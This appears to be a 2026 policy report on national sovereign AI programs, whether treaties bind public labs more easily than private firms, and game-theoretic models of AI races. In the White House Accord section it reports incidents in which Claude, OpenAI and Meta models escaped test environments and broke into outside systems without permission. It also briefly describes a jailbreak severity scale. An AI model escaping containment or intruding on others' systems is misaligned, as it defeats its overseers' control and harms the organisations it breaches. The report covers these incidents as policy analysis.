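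Fear of dependence is probably not the only cause. Countries that already had a project started about 70 percent of the new ones in the first half of 2026, and every country with a project in 2023 has since added more. Some of this could be ordinary bureaucratic growth, as when a ministry that has built one computing centre asks for money to expand it. South Korea's change of pace after Claude Mythos began before the order and was a response to what the model could do, whether or not officials feared losing access to it.

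There is also little sign that foreign programs provoked the American order. The administration said it feared that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would misuse advanced models, a concern unrelated to data centres in Europe or India. The order did not obviously speed up American development either. It took two models off the market, and the government then delayed the public release of a third.

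In June, Washington restricted a model partly because of rivalry between the great powers, and its allies then called for models of their own. National programs would make the race worse only if they in turn made developers in the United States or China hurry, and nothing in this episode shows that happening.

The CNAS count for the second half of 2026 will better show how governments responded to the order. More models trained from scratch would be stronger evidence of a response than more data centres, because the order withheld models but did not affect the supply of chips. Budgets or cabinet decisions that cite the order as their reason would be stronger still.

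### When a national model is the right choice

Whether a country should build its own model depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reduces the uncertainty to two variables: how fast the frontier advances, and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Losing access to the best systems would do a country serious harm if the premium is high, but little if it is low.

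Combining the two variables gives four scenarios:

- **Chokepoint World** combines fast progress with a large premium. Huge amounts of compute bring large gains, and developers learn to prevent distillation, the training of a model on a stronger one's outputs. The American lead grows, and Washington has both the means and the motive to restrict access.
- **Tiered Access** suggests a large premium with slower progress, so that a country's place in the queue matters but the best systems do not pull away as quickly.
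- **Transform or Die** suggests fast progress with a small premium. Almost everyone can obtain strong AI, and the countries that fail to reorganise around it fall behind.
- **Adopt for Advantage** suggests slow progress with a small premium, where the gains go to whoever uses widely available AI well.

The case for a national frontier model looks strongest in Chokepoint World, where a cut-off is most likely and most harmful, but such a model is also hardest to build there. A latecomer would need enormous amounts of compute, could not learn from the leader's outputs, and would have to catch up while the leader kept improving. For some middle powers, the Carnegie study instead recommends finding a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Leicht proposes competing in earnest, which middle powers could do only by pooling their money, at a cost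 of about $500 billion over four years.

A national frontier model makes more sense if the premium is large and progress is slower. The country would gain something it could not easily get elsewhere, and it would have time to catch up before its investment lost its value. It would also get closer to the leaders, which is what critics of a wider race fear.

When a frontier model offers little extra value, a country can download an open model and has little reason to pay for a frontier one. A cheaper national model can still be worth having where privacy or control matters more than performance. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

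It is not clear which of these worlds is emerging. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which would make any one restriction a temporary problem. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business tasks, but also that Mythos and the White House's intervention have made access to frontier models a question of sovereignty. These two judgments are compatible, because a bank's customer service may need a much less capable model than its cyber defences do.

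Several other studies recommend something short of a national frontier model. Drawing on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates, Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China either. Leicht and Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) advises middle powers to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes approaches that include specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the two powers.

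Leicht and Ball published their advice four months before the order and assumed that frontier AI would be available to adopt. The events of June made that assumption look weaker, but they did not make frontier models any cheaper to build.

### Would reliable access slow the programs?

If governments build their own AI because they fear being cut off, a credible promise of access should slow their programs. CNAS urges Washington to ease this fear by making access to American AI "more predictable, transparent, and reliable". It still expects the programs to continue, because it thinks no country, not even a close ally, will accept complete dependence. It wants allies to build their programs with American technology rather than try to avoid it.

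A promise of access would probably shrink expensive attempts to match American models the most, since their main benefit is insurance against losing those models. Ticino would still want to translate its confidential documents at home, and some governments would still want a domestic AI industry.

Washington would also have to make the promise believable. Anthropic widened foreign access on 2 June, and ten days later the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Britain was not exempted even though it had helped test them, and Lutnick's letter leaves open the possibility of new restrictions. An ally would consider this record when deciding whether to cancel a ten-year computing program.

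Clear rules would help. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Under the draft, severity depends on how much new capability a technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on new capability because weaker models could do the same things.

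With an agreed scale, allies would know what kind of flaw might lead to a suspension. Washington could still make the political choice to apply the suspension only to foreigners. An ally that supplies something the United States needs is better protected against this, because it can retaliate. Partly for this reason, the Carnegie study finds leverage in the supply chain valuable in almost every scenario.

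The United States may not have long to make a guarantee of access to American AI attractive, because the guarantee becomes less valuable as alternatives improve. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership as a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads.

Even a perfectly reliable supply would not resolve Bengio's concern. Customers would still depend on a supplier that could end their service, and the two countries with the strongest systems could still set terms for everyone else. A government that objects to that arrangement would have reason to keep building its own AI, regardless of what Washington promised.

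## The view that public programs are easier to bind by treaty than private firms

Treaties are made between states, so if governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, each would have to make its own country's developers comply. A government that ran its own AI laboratory could do this by giving its staff an order, while one that relied on private companies would have to pass a law, monitor the companies and take them to court if they disobeyed. On this view, a world with more public programs might be easier to restrain than one in which private firms do all the development, even if it had more developers in total.

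Another argument for this view is that a company that stops a training run may lose customers and investors, whereas a ministry has no shareholders to lose money from the delay. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". His statement is at least consistent with the idea that public shareholders make caution harder.

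### Who makes the argument

Writers rarely make this argument in full. Its parts appear in work on other questions, and some of the writers who supply them do not favour national programs.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest to this view. Belfield compares three ways to build advanced AI: a private project, a national one, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. Competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release systems quickly, and companies, unlike a national project, do not have to bear the consequences of the risks they impose on everyone else. Belfield therefore ranks national projects above private ones for safety, and also for security and legitimacy. But national projects rank lower for peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding harmful races, because other states may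 fear that a government will use its AI against them. Belfield based these rankings on judgement rather than measurement.

The allied partnership ranks best on most criteria, partly because it would suit arms control. Partners would have to tell one another when a large training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this information with rivals. A single government could more easily hide such a run.

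Others argue that private leadership makes AI harder to control. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, note that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas companies lead in AI, and argue that these companies will give too little weight to national interests. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) likewise describes the spread of AI across the private sector as a further obstacle to control. Kissinger and Allison recommend mandatory domestic safety tests and talks between Washington and Beijing, but they do not conclude that governments should build the models.

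Some proposals would put AI development under a joint public project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes part of the danger to competition between separate companies and suggests that a single global project would let a treaty's signatories keep restricting it as needed. It also warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any one signatory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft treaty text for a project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat.

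These proposals would replace many developers with one, while most sovereign AI programs add a public or subsidised developer to the private ones that already exist. Seoul could easily stop a Korean state laboratory, but that would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic. The treaty argument therefore supports nationalising the leading companies better than it supports starting new programs elsewhere. Treaties are not a standard theme even in the debate about nationalisation. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth as the usual reasons for nationalising. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

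### How a treaty reaches a laboratory

Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) makes a treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to carry it out in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A government could not, for example, defend a breach by saying that its parliament had refused to pass the necessary statute. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

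Companies are not normally parties to treaties. Article 3 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* recognises that agreements between states and other "subjects of international law" may have legal force under other rules, but this mainly concerns bodies such as international organisations. A company's agreement with a government is usually a contract under national law or a non-binding promise.

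A state can act only through people and organisations, so international law needs a rule of attribution, which decides when an act counts as the act of a state. The standard account comes from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not themselves a treaty, but courts widely rely on them. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and that conduct can be a failure to act. Three tests matter most for an AI developer:

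- **State organs (Article 4).** Whatever a ministry, army or government agency does in its official capacity is an act of the state, even if it is commercial.
- **Bodies with public powers (Article 5).** A separate body's conduct counts when the law has given it governmental authority and it is using that authority. An airline that carries out immigration checks is one example.
- **State instructions or control (Article 8).** Private conduct counts when someone acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, as VKP's *Attribution of acts or omissions to the state* explains.

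Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming officials who disobeyed it. The conduct of state organs and bodies with public powers counts as the state's own even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, provided they act in an official capacity.

Neither ownership nor funding alone makes a state responsible for a company's acts. According to Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, a company's separate legal personality creates a strong presumption that it is not a state organ, and a claimant must overcome it by showing that the company is closely integrated into the structure of the state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American money, training and equipment did not by themselves make the United States responsible for the acts of Nicaragua's contra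 rebels. The court required proof that the United States had effective control of the particular operations.

If a company's conduct meets none of these tests, the state is responsible only for its own response. The usual standard is due diligence, which requires the state to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, generally by passing suitable laws and enforcing them. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied this standard to deep-sea mining in 2011. It advised that a state sponsoring a private contractor must regulate and supervise the contractor, but is not automatically liable when the contractor breaks the rules.

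Human rights law also binds states more directly than private firms. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, but acknowledges that human rights law does not yet oblige private developers to take precautions against existential threats from AI. It treats this as a gap, given how much of the technology private companies control.

### One forbidden training run, three developers

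Suppose a treaty forbids its parties to train any model with more than an agreed amount of computation, and obliges them to take reasonable steps to stop anyone else in their territory from doing so. A developer in one of the member countries then trains a model above that limit.

| Developer | Is the state in breach? | Who can stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry laboratory | Yes | The minister, by giving an order |
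| A subsidised national company | Yes, if the state instructed or controlled the run, or did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | The company's management, the ministry through its money, shares or computers, or a regulator |
| A firm with no state support | Only if the state did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | The firm's management, or a regulator or court with power under national law |

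The ministry laboratory is the simplest case. Even if its director started the run against orders, the state would be in breach of the treaty and would have to stop the run. The minister could do that without a new statute, and no investor could sue for lost profits.

The subsidised company is the hardest case, and many sovereign AI programs take this form. If a grant agreement required the company to carry out a particular training run, another state could argue that the government had instructed it. If the grant simply supported the company and its managers chose the run, the run probably could not be attributed to the state. South Korea's plan to take equity in its new frontier project would give the ministry more influence, but a shareholding would not settle whether a particular run was the state's act.

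The law is unclear for state-owned companies generally. Baetens (2021) explains that much of international law depends on the distinction between public and private, and that these companies have features of both. United Nations records of the International Law Commission's debates note that a public corporation sometimes acts as an agent of the state and sometimes as a private company. The same uncertainty could eventually extend to American developers. In July 2026, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* criticised Republicans for embracing government ownership stakes in private companies and wanting to nationalise AI firms.

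The best legal reason for preferring public programs is that a private firm acting without government help could train a forbidden model without any state breaching the treaty. The firm cannot breach the treaty because it is not a party to it. Its government could have met its own obligation if it required licences for large training runs, inspected data centres and went to court as soon as it discovered the forbidden run, even if the firm finished training before the judge ruled.

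Better drafting could remove much of the difference. Negotiators could make each party guarantee that no such run takes place in its territory, so that a government could not defend a breach by showing it had made reasonable efforts. Governments might refuse to sign a treaty that made them answerable for companies they could not fully monitor, but those that did sign would have a strong reason to monitor the companies closely.

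### What companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new official term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

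- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
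- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord followed Anthropic's report of four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed similar incidents.

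If companies followed the Accord, outsiders would examine their controls and directors would find it harder to claim ignorance. But The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the document states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). None of the four layers sets a maximum size for a training run or specifies a result that would require a company to stop one.

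Although the president signed the Accord, it is not a treaty, because no other state is a party to it. The signature also gives the US government no control over particular training runs, so it does not make the companies' acts attributable to the United States. If one of the six companies abandoned all four layers, China would have no legal claim under the Accord against the company or the US government.

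A government's public promise can carry more legal weight than a company's. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests, although it had signed no treaty requiring this. A state could make a similar commitment about its own AI laboratory, provided it clearly intended to be bound. Making one on behalf of companies it did not control would be much harder.

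The Accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to write these measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", as Basu reports, while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". If Congress made outside audits compulsory, the companies would remain private but would no longer be free to ignore them.

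### Governing firms through national law

Treaties often bind private firms by requiring governments to regulate them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to ban people and companies in its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the party itself to do, and to make violations a crime. An AI treaty could do the same. Belfield expects regulation of frontier training to affect only five to ten of the world's largest companies, because the necessary data centres are expensive and conspicuous. Governments could first require companies to report large training runs in advance, and at a later stage require them to obtain approval. They could also deny advanced chips to any company that refused.

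The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, showed how quickly a government can act against a firm it does not own. The order restricted the use of finished models but not the training of new ones, and the government might need other powers to restrict training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept national defence contracts, might allow the government to take direct control of AGI development. Belfield reads the act more narrowly, mainly as a power to make companies fill government orders first.

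Khanna (2026) argues in *Who should own AI?* that the state does better as a regulator of AI than as its main developer. A ministry that owned the country's leading model would have to admit its own failure whenever it found a serious breach. If it regulated a private company instead, it could announce the breach and take credit for stopping it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the treaty argument, holding that private governance bodies work across borders more readily than governments and are therefore the most promising long-term route to international cooperation. Such a body could certify developers in several countries without waiting for a treaty, but it could not by itself compel a developer that refused to join. Bostrom would also leave AGI development with one or more corporations, under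 rules set by governments and, where feasible, international agreements. Investors from many countries would own shares, giving them a financial interest in the leading project's success.

Private firms are also easier to punish. Regulators can fine a company and courts can order it to stop, and foreign authorities can do the same if it does business in their territory. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for suppliers of general-purpose models that break its rules. The EU could not fine an American government laboratory this way if the laboratory offered nothing for sale in Europe. National courts generally grant foreign states immunity for acts of government, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Other governments can still impose sanctions or withdraw from the treaty in response,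 but they may hesitate if the state is powerful.

Courts in some countries will enforce a treaty better than courts in others. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, predicts that companies in the United States would largely obey rules on AI while China's ruling party made sure that Chinese developers did not. It states as fact that Beijing intends to cheat, which is the point in dispute. But if the party can decide which rules Chinese companies follow, moving their researchers into a state laboratory would make little difference. The argument that public programs are easier to bind is strongest for countries where the government sincerely wants to restrain its companies but the legislature or courts obstruct it.

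### National security and secrecy

Under existing AI law, governments do not always bind themselves more tightly than companies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, at first seems to support the view that public programs are easier to bind. It applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or take other appropriate measures.

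But the same convention excludes national defence altogether. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect other international law. A public program that served hospitals could therefore fall under the strictest part of the convention, but no longer be covered once the government gave it a security purpose.

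The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its owner, so it can apply to a private defence contractor but not to a public health laboratory. A system that also has civilian uses is subject to the Act for those uses. Still, a government laboratory is more likely than a commercial developer to have no civilian customers.

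Neither law was designed to limit training runs, and both exempt much research on systems not yet in use. A treaty on frontier training could explicitly cover military laboratories, but negotiators would have to persuade security ministries to accept this. Those ministries would have the most to lose if their own government ran the program.

Secrecy creates a related problem. Belfield recalls that the American government hid the funding for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. There was no public debate about the race for the bomb. Companies keep secrets too. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But journalists and investors scrutinize companies, and those that sell shares to the public must disclose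 serious risks, as Anthropic's prospectus did. A classified laboratory can escape most of that scrutiny.

A treaty can make a secret training run illegal without making it any easier to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes governments will be involved in major future projects and treats well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement. It recommends safeguards strong enough to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A company hiding a run from its own government would have far fewer resources than a state hiding one from other states.

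### Would a government want to stop?

A minister who can order a public laboratory to stop can also order it to restart, so public ownership makes a treaty easier to keep or to break, depending on what the government wants. A private company might resist an order to stop, but it might also resist an order to carry out a training run that the treaty forbids, and its employees could expose the attempt.

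Governments can lose money when a public program waits, so the claim that nobody loses is also too simple. A South Korean ministry plans to own shares in a national AI company and would lose money if the company fell behind. Even governments without shares have a financial interest in AI companies' success. Belfield observes that technology firms make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and that no administration would want to bring the market down.

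Governments may also value national advantage more than profit. The congressional commission that called for an American AGI program in 2024 wanted it to be "dedicated to racing", a goal at odds with restraint. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects a successful national project to absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones. That would leave fewer domestic projects for a treaty to cover, but the foreign governments it acted against would have less reason to sign.

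*Should there be just one western AGI project*, published by the research group Forethought, applies this concern to pauses. If the US government centralised development to beat China, it might find slowing down at the crucial moment politically harder, even with a larger lead than it would otherwise have had. Forethought is very uncertain about the overall effect of centralisation but tentatively expects it to be bad, because it would concentrate power.

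Kissinger and Allison worry about private control of AI, but they also write that no great power has ever given up a new technology when it feared that a competitor might use it to threaten its survival. Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons even while under American protection. A public AI program would be harder to stop if its government saw it as a deterrent rather than a research service.

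## Whether an added contestant makes a race more dangerous

Researchers build theoretical models of a simplified race, add a competitor, and work out how the others would respond. They rely on models because nobody can rerun the development of AI with and without a particular national program. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor could gain by changing its own choice alone. A few have also run experiments in which people or language models play the competitors.

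### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Much of this work builds on the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each team has a capability (c), which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also has a safety level (s), from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. The team with the highest c − s wins. Enmity (e), also from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

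A team that abandons every precaution adds only one point to its score, so skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a reckless team can often beat a more skilled one when µ is small.

The results depend on what the teams know. Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect slightly less than s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

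s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without letting the runner-up overtake it, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule with only a brief explanation. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model.

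If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams, again with a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful, because they will probably win anyway.

In the last case, teams do not know even their own capability. A laboratory may know its budget and staff, for example, without knowing whether its approach will work. All the teams then choose the same safety level, µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when the safety level is µ/(en).

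The table gives the average probability of disaster when enmity is 1. This report's author calculated these percentages, and the others below for this model, from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

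The full-information figures for µ = 1 follow from the capability gap between the best two teams. When n teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/(n + 1). With enmity at 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the average danger is n/(n + 1), or 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

More teams generally make a race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the danger from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

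### Where the newcomer enters

The averages hide what happens when one particular competitor joins. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the runner-up's is 0.7. The leader's safety is 0.3, so the danger is 70 percent. A third team now enters:

| Entrant's capability | Gap between the top two | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.3 | 70% |
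| 0.2 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

An entrant at 0.2 changes nothing, because the leader already faces a stronger rival. An entrant at 0.9 replaces the runner-up and cuts the leader's margin by two-thirds. An entrant at 1.5 becomes the new leader with a bigger margin than the old leader's, so the danger falls.

Five teams are more dangerous than two on average because each team's capability is drawn at random, and the extra draws tend to land between the top two or just above them. Governments' capabilities are not random. A country that starts years late with a hundredth of the leader's budget will almost certainly rank near the bottom, so the five-team average greatly overstates its effect on the leader.

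Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity toward every other, but the derivation works for each rival separately. Suppose the entrant at 0.9 is a close ally of the leader, with an enmity of only 0.2. It has no reason to overtake unless the leader's safety rises above 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The hostile runner-up at 0.7 already holds the leader's safety to 0.3, so the ally's entry doesn't make the leader less careful, and the danger stays at 70 percent. A hostile state with the same capability as the ally would raise the danger to 90 percent.

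The model leaves out any harm that losing teams cause. Emery-Xu and colleagues add it in a version with two states, where the danger also depends partly on the loser's precautions. If neither state knows anything about capabilities, this change leads both to choose less safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. A national program far behind the leader can still have its own accident with a dangerous model, so the entrant at 0.2 could add danger even though it does not make anyone hurry.

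### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by adding decisiveness, a measure of how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning. At zero, chance alone decides the winner, so a state gains nothing by cutting corners. As decisiveness rises, even a tiny advantage can settle the race, and the temptation to cut corners grows.

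Whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities depends on how decisive the race is. States may compete less hard if they learn they are far apart, but they may abandon their precautions if they learn they are close. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness passes 6, and more dangerous after that.

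They illustrate this with Cold War history. In the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and hurried its own program. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have calmed that race. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 instead intensified competition by showing that the two countries were close. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to an American satellite program he had neglected. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

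These cases show that each effect is possible, but they do not test the theory. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories, and the missile and satellite races show more about speed than about precautions.

Secrecy creates another problem when rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking a mutual pause becomes more tempting. Public rankings show governments roughly how good released models are, but not what a laboratory has built but not released.

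### Adding equal competitors

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models competition between equally capable laboratories. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable, devotes 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

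A laboratory that arrives sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but going slower gives safety research more time, which lowers the risk at every later stage. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of them all, but each laboratory counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

With three laboratories racing, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated risk for a laboratory to accept it. Under a common rule the figure is 0.25 percentage points, only because profits are worth more when they come sooner. In a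 race it is 8.3 points, of which competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 and the laboratory's disregard for its rivals' losses for 0.5.

Adding laboratories makes each of them race harder:

| Laboratories | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
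| Four or five, racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

This result depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard is constant for any given research share, so that each laboratory is responsible for a smaller part of it as the industry grows. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may do less capability research as rivals join. In Gan's calculations, the total danger still rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five, but Gan does not prove that it always does.

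In Gan's model, every added laboratory brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume instead that the same total resources are split among more firms. They also find that a more divided industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so the direction of the effect does not depend on this choice. But Gan's model also assumes that each newcomer is as capable as the firms already there, so the fourth laboratory in the table does not represent a country that joins with a model two years behind the leaders.

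Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the importance of the prize until racing laboratories spent half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 25 percent instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 points rather than 69. Delay also helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime. Gan finds that without such progress, even a common rule would not slow anyone down, because a longer takeoff would only add months of exposure to dangerous models.

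### Openness, audits and a cautious public program

Gan also considers a limiting case in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. The laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. No laboratory could get ahead of the others, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. And because each laboratory's research would move all of them forward, none could ignore the danger it created for the rest.

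Real openness falls well short of this. A laboratory that publishes its findings six months late keeps a six-month head start, and one that publishes only some of its findings can still race with those it withholds. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which would receive the findings too. A government that releases a model's weights usually does so after training it, and its competitors do not have to publish anything in return. The result therefore only weakly supports the idea that open national models would calm an international race.

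Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. Its audits might still lead companies to do more safety research. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though the laboratories give up some of the added safety to go faster. Also adding a common rule on speed lowers the chance to 4 percent. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

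If only one of the three laboratories slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a rule for all three would bring. Gan notes that rivals might even speed up if one laboratory slowed down slightly, depending on the size of the prize relative to the profits that every surviving firm can expect.

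Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint, and find that the entry of a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some circumstances. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of them work, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. This is the best theoretical case for a national program as a safety measure. It requires a government that would go slowly, and the plans in Seoul and elsewhere to catch up with leading models offer no assurance of that. It probably also requires a project strong enough to influence private developers, but a project that strong could also frighten them into hurrying if they doubted its caution.

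### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Countries can also choose not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does, its AI is safe. The best choice depends on the capability gap, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

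Four "strategic worlds" follow:

| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Losing control would be so costly that racing is not worth it |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a disaster |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader fears disaster and will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

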